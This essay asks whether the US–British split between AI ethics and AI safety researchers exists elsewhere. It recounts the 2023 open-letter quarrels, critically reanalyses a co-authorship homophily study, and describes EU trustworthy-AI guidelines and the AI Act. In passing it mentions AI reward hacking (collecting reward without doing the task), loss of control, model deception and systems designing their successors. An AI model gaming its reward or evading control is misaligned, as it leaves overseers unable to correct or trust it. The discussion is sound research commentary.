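# Whether the division between AI ethics and AI safety camps exists outside the United States and Britain

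## The two camps in the United States and Britain

Researchers and journalists in the United States and Britain often divide the researchers and advocates who work on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) into an ethics camp and a safety camp. The ethics camp studies the harms AI does now, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. The safety camp worries about catastrophic misuse of advanced AI and about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The names have lasted although they are a little misleading, since a discriminatory system is unsafe for the people it harms and human extinction would be an ethical matter.

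In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) point out that both camps object to companies developing AI without restraint and want people to be able to see inside opaque systems and supervise them. The camps disagree about which harms should take priority and what counts as evidence of harm.

### Origins and institutions

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), both fields took formal shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began using AI systems in practice.

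The ethics camp started from those systems. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) traces it to studies that measured whom the products failed. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis software across sex and skin colour, and another team showed that a health algorithm in use referred too few Black patients for care. Such studies require a comparison between groups and access to a product or the people it affects, but no theory of machine intelligence. The researchers came from law, sociology and the study of science and technology as well as from computing. They also looked for causes outside the software, in who had collected the data and who had bought the system. That is why they tend to favour remedies such as audits, documentation of training data, regulation and a say for the communities affected.

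The ethics camp's main venues are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), both of which began in 2018. The camp's American research institutes include AI Now, Data & Society and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded after leaving Google. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute does comparable work.

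The safety camp began with concerns about a machine that did not yet exist. Roytburg and Miller trace its ideas to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who worked at Oxford, and the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom argued that the arrival of a machine far more capable than people could go extremely well or catastrophically badly, so the work of making it safe has to come first. Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. The effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where money and effort do the most good, took up the cause, and philanthropists sympathetic to the movement became important funders.

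In 2016, Dario Amodei and five co-authors turned these worries into engineering questions in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They asked how to stop a system from damaging things its instructions never mentioned, and how to stop it from collecting its reward without doing the task, which is known as reward hacking. They also asked how people could supervise work they had no time to check, how a system could explore while learning without doing damage, and whether it would still behave well in surroundings unlike its training data. Much of the later research on AI safety grew out of these questions.

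The AI safety camp's organisations include the Future of Life Institute, founded in 2014, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. Many of the camp's members work inside AI companies. The camp has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) note in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. Its members publish at the big machine-learning conferences and often in preprints and blog posts.

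Their papers at those conferences are less apocalyptic than the camp's reputation suggests. Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,182 on safety. Nearly three quarters of these concerned interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Twenty-eight were mainly about deception by models, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of uncooperative systems. The count excludes preprints and blog posts, where more of the writing on catastrophe probably appears.

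The present division may not fit these early years. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), a survey of campaigns by AI researchers, has a single section on "Ethics and safety", which lists the Center for Human-Compatible AI and AI Now together as achievements of one community.

### Alignment, frontier models and safety institutes

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. Safety researchers often treat it as a property of the system that could in principle be verified, while ethics researchers ask whose intentions the system serves. Suppose an employer wants fewer applicants over fifty, and its hiring software does exactly that. On a narrow reading the software is aligned, but an ethics researcher would say that this reading leaves out the applicants.

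A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so which models qualify changes with every major release. An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and both have since removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

### The public quarrel, 2021 to 2023

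Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, asked whether language models, programs that learn to predict text, had grown too big. They began with environmental harm, citing an earlier estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They argued that this harm often fell on people the models did not serve, such as speakers of Dhivehi in the Maldives, which may be under water by 2100. They also argued that text from the internet overrepresents dominant and often bigoted views, and that datasets had become too large for anyone to document.

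"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system that stitches together word sequences according to probability, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". Readers supply the meaning and can get it wrong. Israeli police once arrested a Palestinian man because translation software had turned his "good morning" into "attack them".

The paper lists its fourth author as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", a pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who had overseen ethical AI research at Google. Gebru had already lost her job there over the paper. Silva and Oduro, like Gebru herself, call this a firing, while the company called it a resignation. The paper criticizes researchers for misdirecting their effort into chasing benchmark scores with ever larger models, but neither the paper nor Gebru's departure was yet part of a quarrel with the safety camp.

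The two camps clashed two years later over the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories, including Elon Musk, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The letter warned of present or near-future harms, such as propaganda and lost jobs, and of nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. The institute cited a dozen works, including *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, to support the letter's opening claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" could pose profound risks.

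Its authors objected to the letter within days. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but called it dangerous "to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). Their reply, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, attributed the harms to the acts of people and corporations, and asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

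The Future of Life Institute responded in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed discrimination, misinformation, concentrated economic power and damage to workers and the environment as real harms, named regulations against them that it had supported, and wrote that these and the larger risks were "not mutually exclusive challenges". Critics had asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" could mean, and the institute proposed using the total computation used in training as a proxy for a model's power.

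On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the risk to human existence as well, but the statement itself mentioned no present harm from AI. According to Fortune (2023), Emily Bender replied on Twitter that the concern should be about the real harms done by corporations and their staff, "not abt Skynet".

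Campaigners have kept writing letters, and more than 134,000 people have signed the Future of Life Institute's 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence. In July 2026, staff from several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported particular worry about systems that design their own successors.

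### The complaints and the replies

The ethics camp's main complaint is that talk of extinction distracts from present harm. Money, talent and political attention are limited, so devoting them to a speculative disaster leaves less for people whom AI systems have already denied jobs or loans. Roytburg and Miller call this deferred justice, because equity is postponed until someone has solved the problems of the future. Critics add that stories about all-powerful machines serve as advertising for the companies that build them.

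Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, break this argument into steps and doubt each one. They doubt that talk of extinction caused the rush of investment in AI, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT set off the investment and the worry followed. Even if the talk did attract money, the argument's proponents would still have to show that the money keeps anyone from dealing with present harms.

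*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Hoes and Gilardi exposed people to narratives of existential risk. The participants became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. This is some evidence against the psychological version of the complaint, in which worry about one simply displaces worry about the other, but a ministry with a fixed budget may behave differently.

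Silva and Oduro direct the complaint at institutions. Large AI companies publish frameworks listing the model capabilities that would require them to add safeguards. Most of these frameworks cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Few contain any trigger for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover discriminatory outcomes. Silva and Oduro's figures on research fit the distraction argument less well. Safety grew from 0.5 percent of conference papers in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025 and overtook ethics, but ethics kept a share of between 5 and 7 percent, and its yearly output rose from 318 papers to 1,213. These totals do not suggest that safety research displaced ethics research, although paper counts are a poor measure of money or political attention, and ethics might have grown faster without a competitor.

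The safety camp, in turn, objects that attention to present systems neglects larger dangers from future ones. When *Rolling Stone* asked Hinton about the risks Gebru had described, he called being replaced by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told another interviewer that other issues stop mattering once everyone is extinct. The argument behind both remarks is that extinction is irreversible. A government can withdraw a discriminatory system, even belatedly, but nobody can reverse an extinction, so waiting for documented harm would be the wrong policy. Hendrycks makes the case more gently, using the example of pandemics, which few members of the public thought about before COVID-19.

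Ethics researchers have responded in different ways. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite work arguing that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack, though this argument weakens as the systems improve. Silva and Oduro ask who gets to decide what counts as a catastrophe and argue that anti-Black racism has been one for centuries, an objection that progress in AI does not weaken.

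### Researchers who fit neither camp

Many people find the labels a poor fit. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argued that AI already in use could make other existential threats worse, a concern that belongs to both camps or to neither. The Future of Life Institute also cited the paper in its pause letter. Shiri Dori-Hacohen objected to that use of her work, telling Reuters that AI does not need to reach human-level intelligence to worsen such risks.

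Definitions do not clearly separate the camps either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any project aimed at reducing harm from AI counts as AI safety. That view would place most of the ethics camp within the safety camp, but they show that it clashes with how safety researchers and organisations talk. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) notes that people who work on alignment are sometimes counted as a third camp and sometimes as a branch of one of the other two. When Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers, they replaced the two labels with a choice among technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, so as not to exclude anyone who fit neither camp. They recruited mainly through the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose conference draws both sides. Such meeting places are still unusual, and Roytburg and Miller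 found that about 83 percent of co-authorship links joined members of the same camp.

Nearly all of this history took place in English, among people who read the same newspapers and often worked for the same few companies. It leaves open whether the division between the ethics and safety camps exists outside the United States and Britain. According to the structural explanation, Anglophone funding, media and academic structures produced the split.

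## What counts as a division, and how one has been measured

A division among people who worry about AI can mean at least three things. The weakest is a difference of topic, where discrimination and loss of control appear in different documents or papers. The next is a separation of people, where those who work on discrimination rarely work with those who work on loss of control. The strongest is rivalry, where each side says the other's work takes attention or money from what matters. The American and British quarrel of 2023 was a rivalry, but a country can have plenty of documents on both subjects without a rivalry between the people who work on them.

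### Telling the three senses apart

A difference in topic does not by itself show a division between people. A ministry might publish guidelines on biased hiring software one year and a plan for testing dangerous models the next. Sorting its publications by subject would produce two groups, even if the same civil servants wrote all of them.

Groups can also be separate without being rivals. For example, a law faculty might study credit scoring while an engineering institute across town studies how models fail. They never share a paper or a grant, but neither thinks the other is wasting public money. Most university departments relate to each other this way. The order of the three senses is only rough, though, since two colleagues in the same office can be rivals for one budget.

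Each sense of division requires different evidence. A researcher can establish a difference of topic in a new country from documents alone. Silva and Oduro provide this kind of evidence for English-language conferences. They found that 78 percent of the ethics papers they classified mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 11 percent of the safety papers, and that fewer than 9 percent of the safety papers use the vocabulary of ethics. Opinion surveys and counts of national guidelines also mostly provide evidence about topic.

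Measuring a separation of people requires records of who wrote papers together, who sat on which committees, and who spoke at whose conferences. The country must also have both groups. A country with forty researchers on discrimination and nobody working on loss of control has no separation in this sense, but it isn't an example of the two camps getting along either.

The evidence for rivalry is what people say about each other in open letters, interviews, parliamentary hearings and the local press, including in the local language. A Kenyan researcher who accuses Californian philanthropists of ignoring data workers is taking part in an American dispute. The accusation would be evidence of a Kenyan rivalry only if it were aimed at a Kenyan safety camp.

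### Roytburg and Miller's study

In December 2025 Roytburg and Miller published what they describe as the first large-scale quantitative evidence of the split. They used co-authorship to measure how separate the researchers in the two camps are. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025: four on machine learning, five on language processing, and three on ethics or on secure and trustworthy systems.

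Most of these papers concern neither ethics nor safety, so Roytburg and Miller filtered them twice. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, and 11,831 papers matched at least one. When they tested the keywords on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, false positives ran at 41 percent for safety and 56 percent for ethics. They therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of every match and keep only papers mainly about ethics or safety, which left 6,442. Two human annotators checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113.

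Roytburg and Miller also used the keywords to score each paper, dividing its number of safety matches by its total matches, so a paper with two safety keywords and one ethics keyword scored two thirds. They counted papers that scored 1 as pure safety (2,874 papers), papers that scored 0 as pure ethics (2,959), and the rest as mixed (609, or 9.5 percent). They scored authors the same way, adding up the matches across each author's papers.

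The network links authors who have written a paper together. It excludes everyone with only one paper, which removed 78 percent of the authors and left 4,564. Of these, 27 percent were pure safety, 22 percent pure ethics and 51 percent mixed.

Roytburg and Miller's main result was a homophily of 83.1 percent, meaning that 83.1 percent of the links between co-authors joined members of the same group. They also counted the steps between authors, where co-authors are one step apart, a co-author's co-author is two steps away, and so on. Among pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, 16.9 percent were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent when Roytburg and Miller kept the network the same but shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors.

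### Homophily and chance

A homophily of 83.1 percent means little without knowing what random pairing would produce. If nine tenths of the people at a party are accountants, most conversations will be between accountants even if nobody cares about anyone's job. According to *Combinatorial Characterizations and Impossibilities for Higher-order Homophily* (2021), the usual baseline for a single group is its share of all the people in the network.

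For the network as a whole, the chance level is the probability that both ends of a random link fall in the same group. To work it out from the shares of authors, one has to assume that authors pair up without regard to group and that every author has the same number of links. One also has to decide what to do with the mixed authors. If they form a third group, the chance level is

0.27² + 0.22² + 0.51² ≈ 0.38, or 38 percent.

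If they are left out, safety authors make up 55 percent of the remainder and ethics authors 45 percent, and the chance level is

0.55² + 0.45² ≈ 0.51, or 51 percent.

The higher figure is the right one to use, because the published results fit a count with two groups. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links went to other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links went to other ethics authors. If these percentages ignore any third group, then for every link between the two groups there were 2.77 links between safety authors and 2.14 between ethics authors. That means 4.91 of every 5.91 links stayed within a group, an overall homophily of 83.1 percent, which matches the reported figure. The same calculation reproduces all ten overall figures in their homophily results to within rounding, including those for networks with the best-connected authors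 removed.

Out of every 100 links, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed between the camps. These counts support the assumption of equal links. Counting both ends of each link, safety authors held 55 percent of the ends, the same as their share of the pure authors, so the chance level stays at 51 percent. Random pairing would have put about 49 links in 100 between the camps, roughly three times the actual number.

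| Measure | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Links within the same camp | 83.1% | about 51% |
| Safety authors' links to safety authors | 73.5% | about 55% |
| Ethics authors' links to ethics authors | 68.2% | about 45% |
| Safety–ethics pairs within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest paths between camps that run through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The chance levels in the first three rows come from the calculation above, and those in the last two come from Roytburg and Miller's shuffled labels. Ethics authors exceed their chance level by more than safety authors do, although the raw percentages make safety authors seem to keep more to their own camp.

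### How far to trust the measurement

The biggest weakness is that the keywords create the groups. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list and "transparency" is on the ethics list, so an audit of face-recognition software could count as mixed because its abstract mentions testing. "Trustworthy AI", the European Union's term for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, is an ethics keyword, while "AI robustness" is a safety keyword. The language model filtered which papers stayed in the study, but the keywords still determined which side they were on.

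Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's. The labels matched closely for ethics, but Roytburg and Miller's safety group was broader because it included general work on robustness and explainability. Many people who do such work have probably never thought much about human extinction, so some of the measured gap may be the ordinary one between engineers and social scientists.

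A subtler problem is that the same papers determine both the authors' labels and the links between them. If two people have written one paper together and one paper each with others, the joint paper is half of each person's record, so it pulls both towards the same label even if they were paired at random. Suppose every author has two papers, a coin toss labels each paper safety or ethics, and another toss decides the label of any author with one of each. About 63 percent of links would then join authors on the same side, rather than 50 percent. Shuffling the labels among authors does not correct for this, because it breaks the connection between authors and their papers. Shuffling the labels among papers and then recalculating the authors' labels would be a fairer test.

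Because authors inherit their labels from their papers, a pure safety author can never be directly linked to a pure ethics author. Anyone who has written with a pure safety author has at least one safety paper, and so cannot be pure ethics. If Roytburg and Miller had left out the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100 percent. They probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they leaned towards, in which case many of the 17 links in 100 between the two sides involve people who had already written on both subjects.

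Half of the repeat authors are mixed, although fewer than a tenth of the papers are. The people are therefore much less separated than the topics, and many researchers write a safety paper one year and an ethics paper another. Some mixing would happen by chance. If authors picked their papers at random from the 6,442, about 59 percent of those with exactly two papers would be mixed, and more of those with three or four. The actual figure of 51 percent is lower, so authors do specialise, but far less strictly than they would if the two camps were completely separate.

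Large teams may also distort the count. A paper with 50 authors creates 1,225 links, as many as about 400 papers with three authors each, and all of them carry that one paper's label. *What holds AI safety together*, a co-authorship study of 200 safety papers by doctoral students in social science, gives each link less weight the more authors a paper has. Roytburg and Miller weight links by how many papers two people have shared, which does not solve the problem. The doctoral students also chose their papers by hand, because they worried that keywords would distort a fragmented field. Their sample has the opposite fault, since it contains what safety researchers already regard as their canon.

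Roytburg and Miller emphasize how few people connect the two camps. The best-connected 1 percent of authors, some 46 people, lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But with the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure is still 52.9 percent. A few prolific researchers connect most scientific networks, and this one would depend on them almost as heavily if the camps did not exist. Removing the 100 best-connected authors reduces the share to zero with both the real and the shuffled labels.

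The number of steps is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Within five steps, 23.6 percent of safety–safety pairs were connected, compared with 16.9 percent of cross-camp pairs and 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a given safety researcher than to another given ethics researcher. Within seven steps, the gap between cross-camp pairs and the average for pairs inside a camp was no longer statistically significant. The distance between safety and ethics authors seems to arise partly because ethics authors are far from everyone, including each other.

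These objections don't eliminate the separation. Even against a chance level of 63 percent, 83 percent is high, and the step counts don't explain why direct collaborations between the two sides are so scarce. People who publish on safety and ethics at these conferences do seem to work mostly with their own side, but less than the 83 percent figure suggests. That figure also leaves out preprints and blog posts, so the separation could be wider outside the conferences.

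### Co-authorship and rivalry

Co-authorship cannot show rivalry, because two people who have never written together may be enemies or may never have heard of each other. Citations would not settle whether two people are rivals either, because people cite work they despise as well as work they admire. A citation count would record the pause letter's citation of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as a link between the camps, even though that citation helped start the fight.

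Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh came closer by examining how papers discuss the other field. They gathered 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers and had a language model score how directly each one engaged with the other side and how far it combined the two sets of concerns. Only 32 papers (1.48 percent of the ethics papers and 0.34 percent of the safety papers) openly confronted the other field. Another 59 were serious attempts to connect the two, and 72 placed them side by side without engaging much with the other field's arguments. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call the category containing the remaining 95.4 percent "disengagement."

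The two researchers describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring cannot detect a refusal. It counts a paper as disengaged if it never mentions the other field, and most papers on a topic like the fairness of loan decisions have no reason to discuss loss of control. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. The figures for the small categories are also somewhat uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and sometimes changed their minds.

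Still, 32 papers out of more than 3,500 is very few, and twice as many would be too. In their published research the two camps mostly ignore each other. The hostility of 2023 took place in open letters, on social media and in interviews, so a researcher looking for rivalry in another country would do better to start with those than with journals.

### No breakdown by country

Roytburg and Miller give no figures by country in either the December 2025 version of their study or the 2026 conference version. They have published their code and data, so somebody could add the authors' affiliations and calculate homophily for each country.

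Papers have been counted by country for each field separately. *Whose fairness?* (2026) found 389 papers on bias in AI with authors in the United States, 79 in Britain, 60 each in China and Germany, and 25 in India. For safety, *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), ranks China second overall, although it counts only papers with an English title or abstract. Among organisations, ETO lists Carnegie Mellon first with 646 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024, followed by Tsinghua University with 588 and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with 494. These totals show where each kind of research happens, but not whether, for example, bias researchers in Beijing ever work with safety researchers there.

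Pooling all countries can create a division that exists in none of them. If every researcher in one country wrote about safety, every researcher in another wrote about ethics, and all of them chose co-authors only from their own country, homophily would be 100 percent, but neither country would have two camps. The actual differences between countries are far less extreme. Still, the United States has more than six times as many papers on bias as China, and two Chinese institutions are among the top three producers of safety research, so geography may account for some of the 83.1 percent.

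A breakdown by country would be hard to interpret where one camp is small. In a country with 200 ethics researchers and 20 safety researchers, random pairing alone would give a homophily of about 83 percent, the figure that Roytburg and Miller treat as evidence of a schism. Statisticians often use a measure called assortativity, which subtracts the chance level, but it can also mislead when the groups differ greatly in size. In simulations for *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks* (2022), assortativity fell from 0.6 towards zero as the smaller group shrank, even though people's preference for their own group stayed fixed. A country with a tiny safety camp could therefore have a low score even if the two camps were separate.

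The 83.1 percent figure covers an international population of researchers who publish in English at a dozen conferences, so it does not measure the split in the United States and Britain separately from the split elsewhere. If Anglophone funding, media and universities produced the split, homophily should be further above chance among American and British authors than among authors elsewhere, but the published figures are not enough to test this.

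## "Trustworthy AI" in European Union law and guidelines

European Union (EU) officials use one term, trustworthy AI, for concerns that people in the United States and Britain often divide between ethics and safety. The term comes from a group of 52 experts whom the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines. In 2024 lawmakers put it in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. People still disagreed about which dangers the term covered. The experts argued about superintelligence until the guidelines were finished in 2019, and in 2025 a code of practice under the Act led to an argument about discrimination.

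### The 2019 guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) divided trustworthy AI into two components. The first was an "ethical purpose", meaning that a system respected existing law, ethical principles and fundamental rights such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. The second was technical robustness, because a badly made system can do harm even if everyone involved means well. A footnote lists earlier sets of principles that the draft drew on, including the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute organised. The safety camp's ideas were therefore among the guidelines' sources from the start.

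Smuha (2019), who coordinated the group that drafted the guidelines, describes the process in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. More than 500 people and organisations commented on the draft. Many complained that it conflated law and ethics, and some suspected that companies would offer voluntary ethics as a substitute for regulation. The group assigned a small team of lawyers to separate the two. The final version came out on 8 April 2019. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises it as saying that trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust.

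Below these three components are seven requirements:

1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental wellbeing
7. accountability

Most of the list would be familiar to anyone in the American or British ethics camp. The guidelines use "safety" more narrowly than the safety camp does. Under that heading, the group put resistance to attack, a fallback plan, accuracy, reliability and reproducible results, all of which engineers would also want from ordinary software, such as the software in a lift. Human oversight is closer to the safety camp's worry about loss of control, but the guidelines pair it with fundamental rights, and it mostly concerns people's ability to question or override a particular decision.

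The group had to adopt the text by consensus, which took nine meetings. Smuha recalls that the computer scientists and the ethicists understood even the word "bias" differently. Although every member had the right to publish a dissent, none did.

### What the group took out

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were responsible for defining red lines, meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. After holding workshops, they proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and systems that conceal that they are machines. Klöver and Fanta report in *No red lines* that industry members pressed the group to drop the term, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" appears in the final text. Of the group's 52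 members, 26 came from companies or their lobby groups and four were experts in ethics.

Metzinger's conclusion that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles goes a little too far. Smuha quotes a passage in the final guidelines under which some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and developers should not proceed with a system in a given form if they can find no ethically acceptable trade-off. Several of the proposed red lines also remained as examples of "critical concerns". The group had removed a list of prohibitions, though, and a company can accept a general principle about dignity much more easily than a ban on face recognition.

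The December 2018 draft had a short subsection on long-term risks, including artificial consciousness, machines that make their own moral judgements, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. A footnote warned that such a system "might lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had been careful. This is the safety camp's central worry, and it appeared on EU letterhead more than four years before the pause letter. The draft called these scenarios speculative and probably very unlikely, but argued that the possible harm was large enough to justify some research. It also acknowledged that the members had not agreed on any of this.

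Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the passage on long-term risks stayed in the guidelines. The final text reduced it to a footnote, which records that some members regarded superintelligence and the like as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". According to Smuha, the subject caused more discussion than any other, lasting until the final hour of the last meeting. Nearly all the members accepted that long-term risks deserved study, but they disagreed about whether AGI was one.

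This early European dispute over superintelligence, which included a threat to resign, resembled the Anglophone quarrel but had different sides. Metzinger, the most prominent defender of the passage on long-term risks, had also wanted to ban face recognition. Dignum and Floridi were ethicists too. Smuha adds that members' opinions on this question often did not follow the interests they represented, so the dispute did not divide industry from civil society either. It was also not purely continental, since Floridi was then a professor at Oxford.

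### Metzinger's objection

On the day the guidelines came out, Metzinger attacked them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* quotes him at length. He described the guidelines as "a compromise of which I am not proud", though also the best in the world on their subject. He called the term "trustworthy AI" "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He argued that an untrustworthy company or government with a reliable, robust system would behave badly more efficiently. He thought the phrase served to develop markets, with an ethics debate as decoration. He also accused the group of ignoring long-term risks.

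The group had anticipated the point about people and machines. Smuha cites a paragraph in the final guidelines that applies trustworthiness to everyone and everything involved in a system throughout its life, including the people who build and use it. This answers the objection to the wording but does less to address the practical worry, since voluntary guidelines give nobody the power to make a dishonest company honest. A year later, *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article by ethicists in Tagesspiegel Background, made much the same argument about the Commission's next policy paper, using the governments of Hungary and Poland and the companies Facebook and Google as examples.

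Metzinger's second charge was "ethics washing". He told university leaders that companies organise ethical debates to delay regulation, Times Higher Education reported. Smuha answers that the Commission had asked the group for both non-binding guidelines and policy recommendations. In its recommendations of June 2019, the group urged the EU to explore binding rules on the critical concerns. The Commission proposed a law in April 2021, two years after the guidelines were published.

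### The AI Act's tiers

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. The first recital of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law usually known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gives the Act's aims as promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, supporting innovation, and ensuring a high level of protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. EU product law has traditionally protected health and safety by requiring manufacturers to show that products such as toys and lifts are safe before selling them. Legislators applied the same approach to AI and extended it to protect fundamental rights.

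How much a company has to do depends on how its AI is used. The table gives the dates as they stood in early December 2026, after the Omnibus.

| Category | Examples | What follows | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Ban | 2 February 2025 |
| Prohibitions added in 2026 | AI-made intimate images of real people without consent, child sexual abuse material | Ban | 2 December 2026 |
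| High-risk uses | Hiring, education, credit, law enforcement | Checks before sale and during use | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products | AI safety components in medical devices | Checks within product law | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems that could deceive | Chatbots, synthetic images | Disclosure or marking | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for marking by older generators |
| General-purpose models | Large language models | Documentation, and more for models with systemic risk | 2 August 2025 |

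The Act imposes few or no duties for other systems, such as spam filters. Some of Metzinger's red lines appear in the first row. The Act bans social scoring and restricts police use of live face recognition in public places, with exceptions. Autonomous weapons, another of his red lines, are absent because the Act does not apply to military systems.

The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses by sixteen months and those for high-risk products by a year. The European Union's main reasons were that technical standards were late and that member states were late in setting up their supervisory authorities, which left companies with a heavier burden than expected. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still in draft when the amendments came out.

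### Trust and acceptable risk

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), the Oxford researchers Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a criticism related to Metzinger's, arguing that the EU has equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. An official can declare a risk acceptable after comparing a file of documents with a standard, but people decide for themselves whether to trust a system, often because of the institution that uses it rather than the system itself. Claimants might distrust a benefits office's software even if it satisfied every article of the Act, because the office once wrongly accused their neighbours of fraud. An official stamp could also lead people to trust a system more than it deserved.

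The 2019 guidelines partly answer this criticism because their definition of trustworthiness covers the benefits office as well as the software. The Act's detailed duties mostly concern testing, documents and supervision, and deleting the word "trustworthy" from the law would not change them. The criticism therefore applies more to how the Commission promotes the Act than to the Act itself.

The idea of acceptable risk also helps explain how one law could cover both ethics and safety concerns. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. This definition covers both a biased credit score and an engineered virus, though it suits the virus better. People who work on fundamental rights tend to be uneasy about it, because a person who has suffered unlawful discrimination has a complaint however rarely the software discriminates.

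### Systemic risk and the computing threshold

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use, so it had few rules for a single model that could write poems, screen job applicants and help with chemistry. Negotiators added rules for general-purpose models while ChatGPT was becoming popular. All companies that sell such models have to document them. Companies with the most capable models have further duties because of systemic risk.

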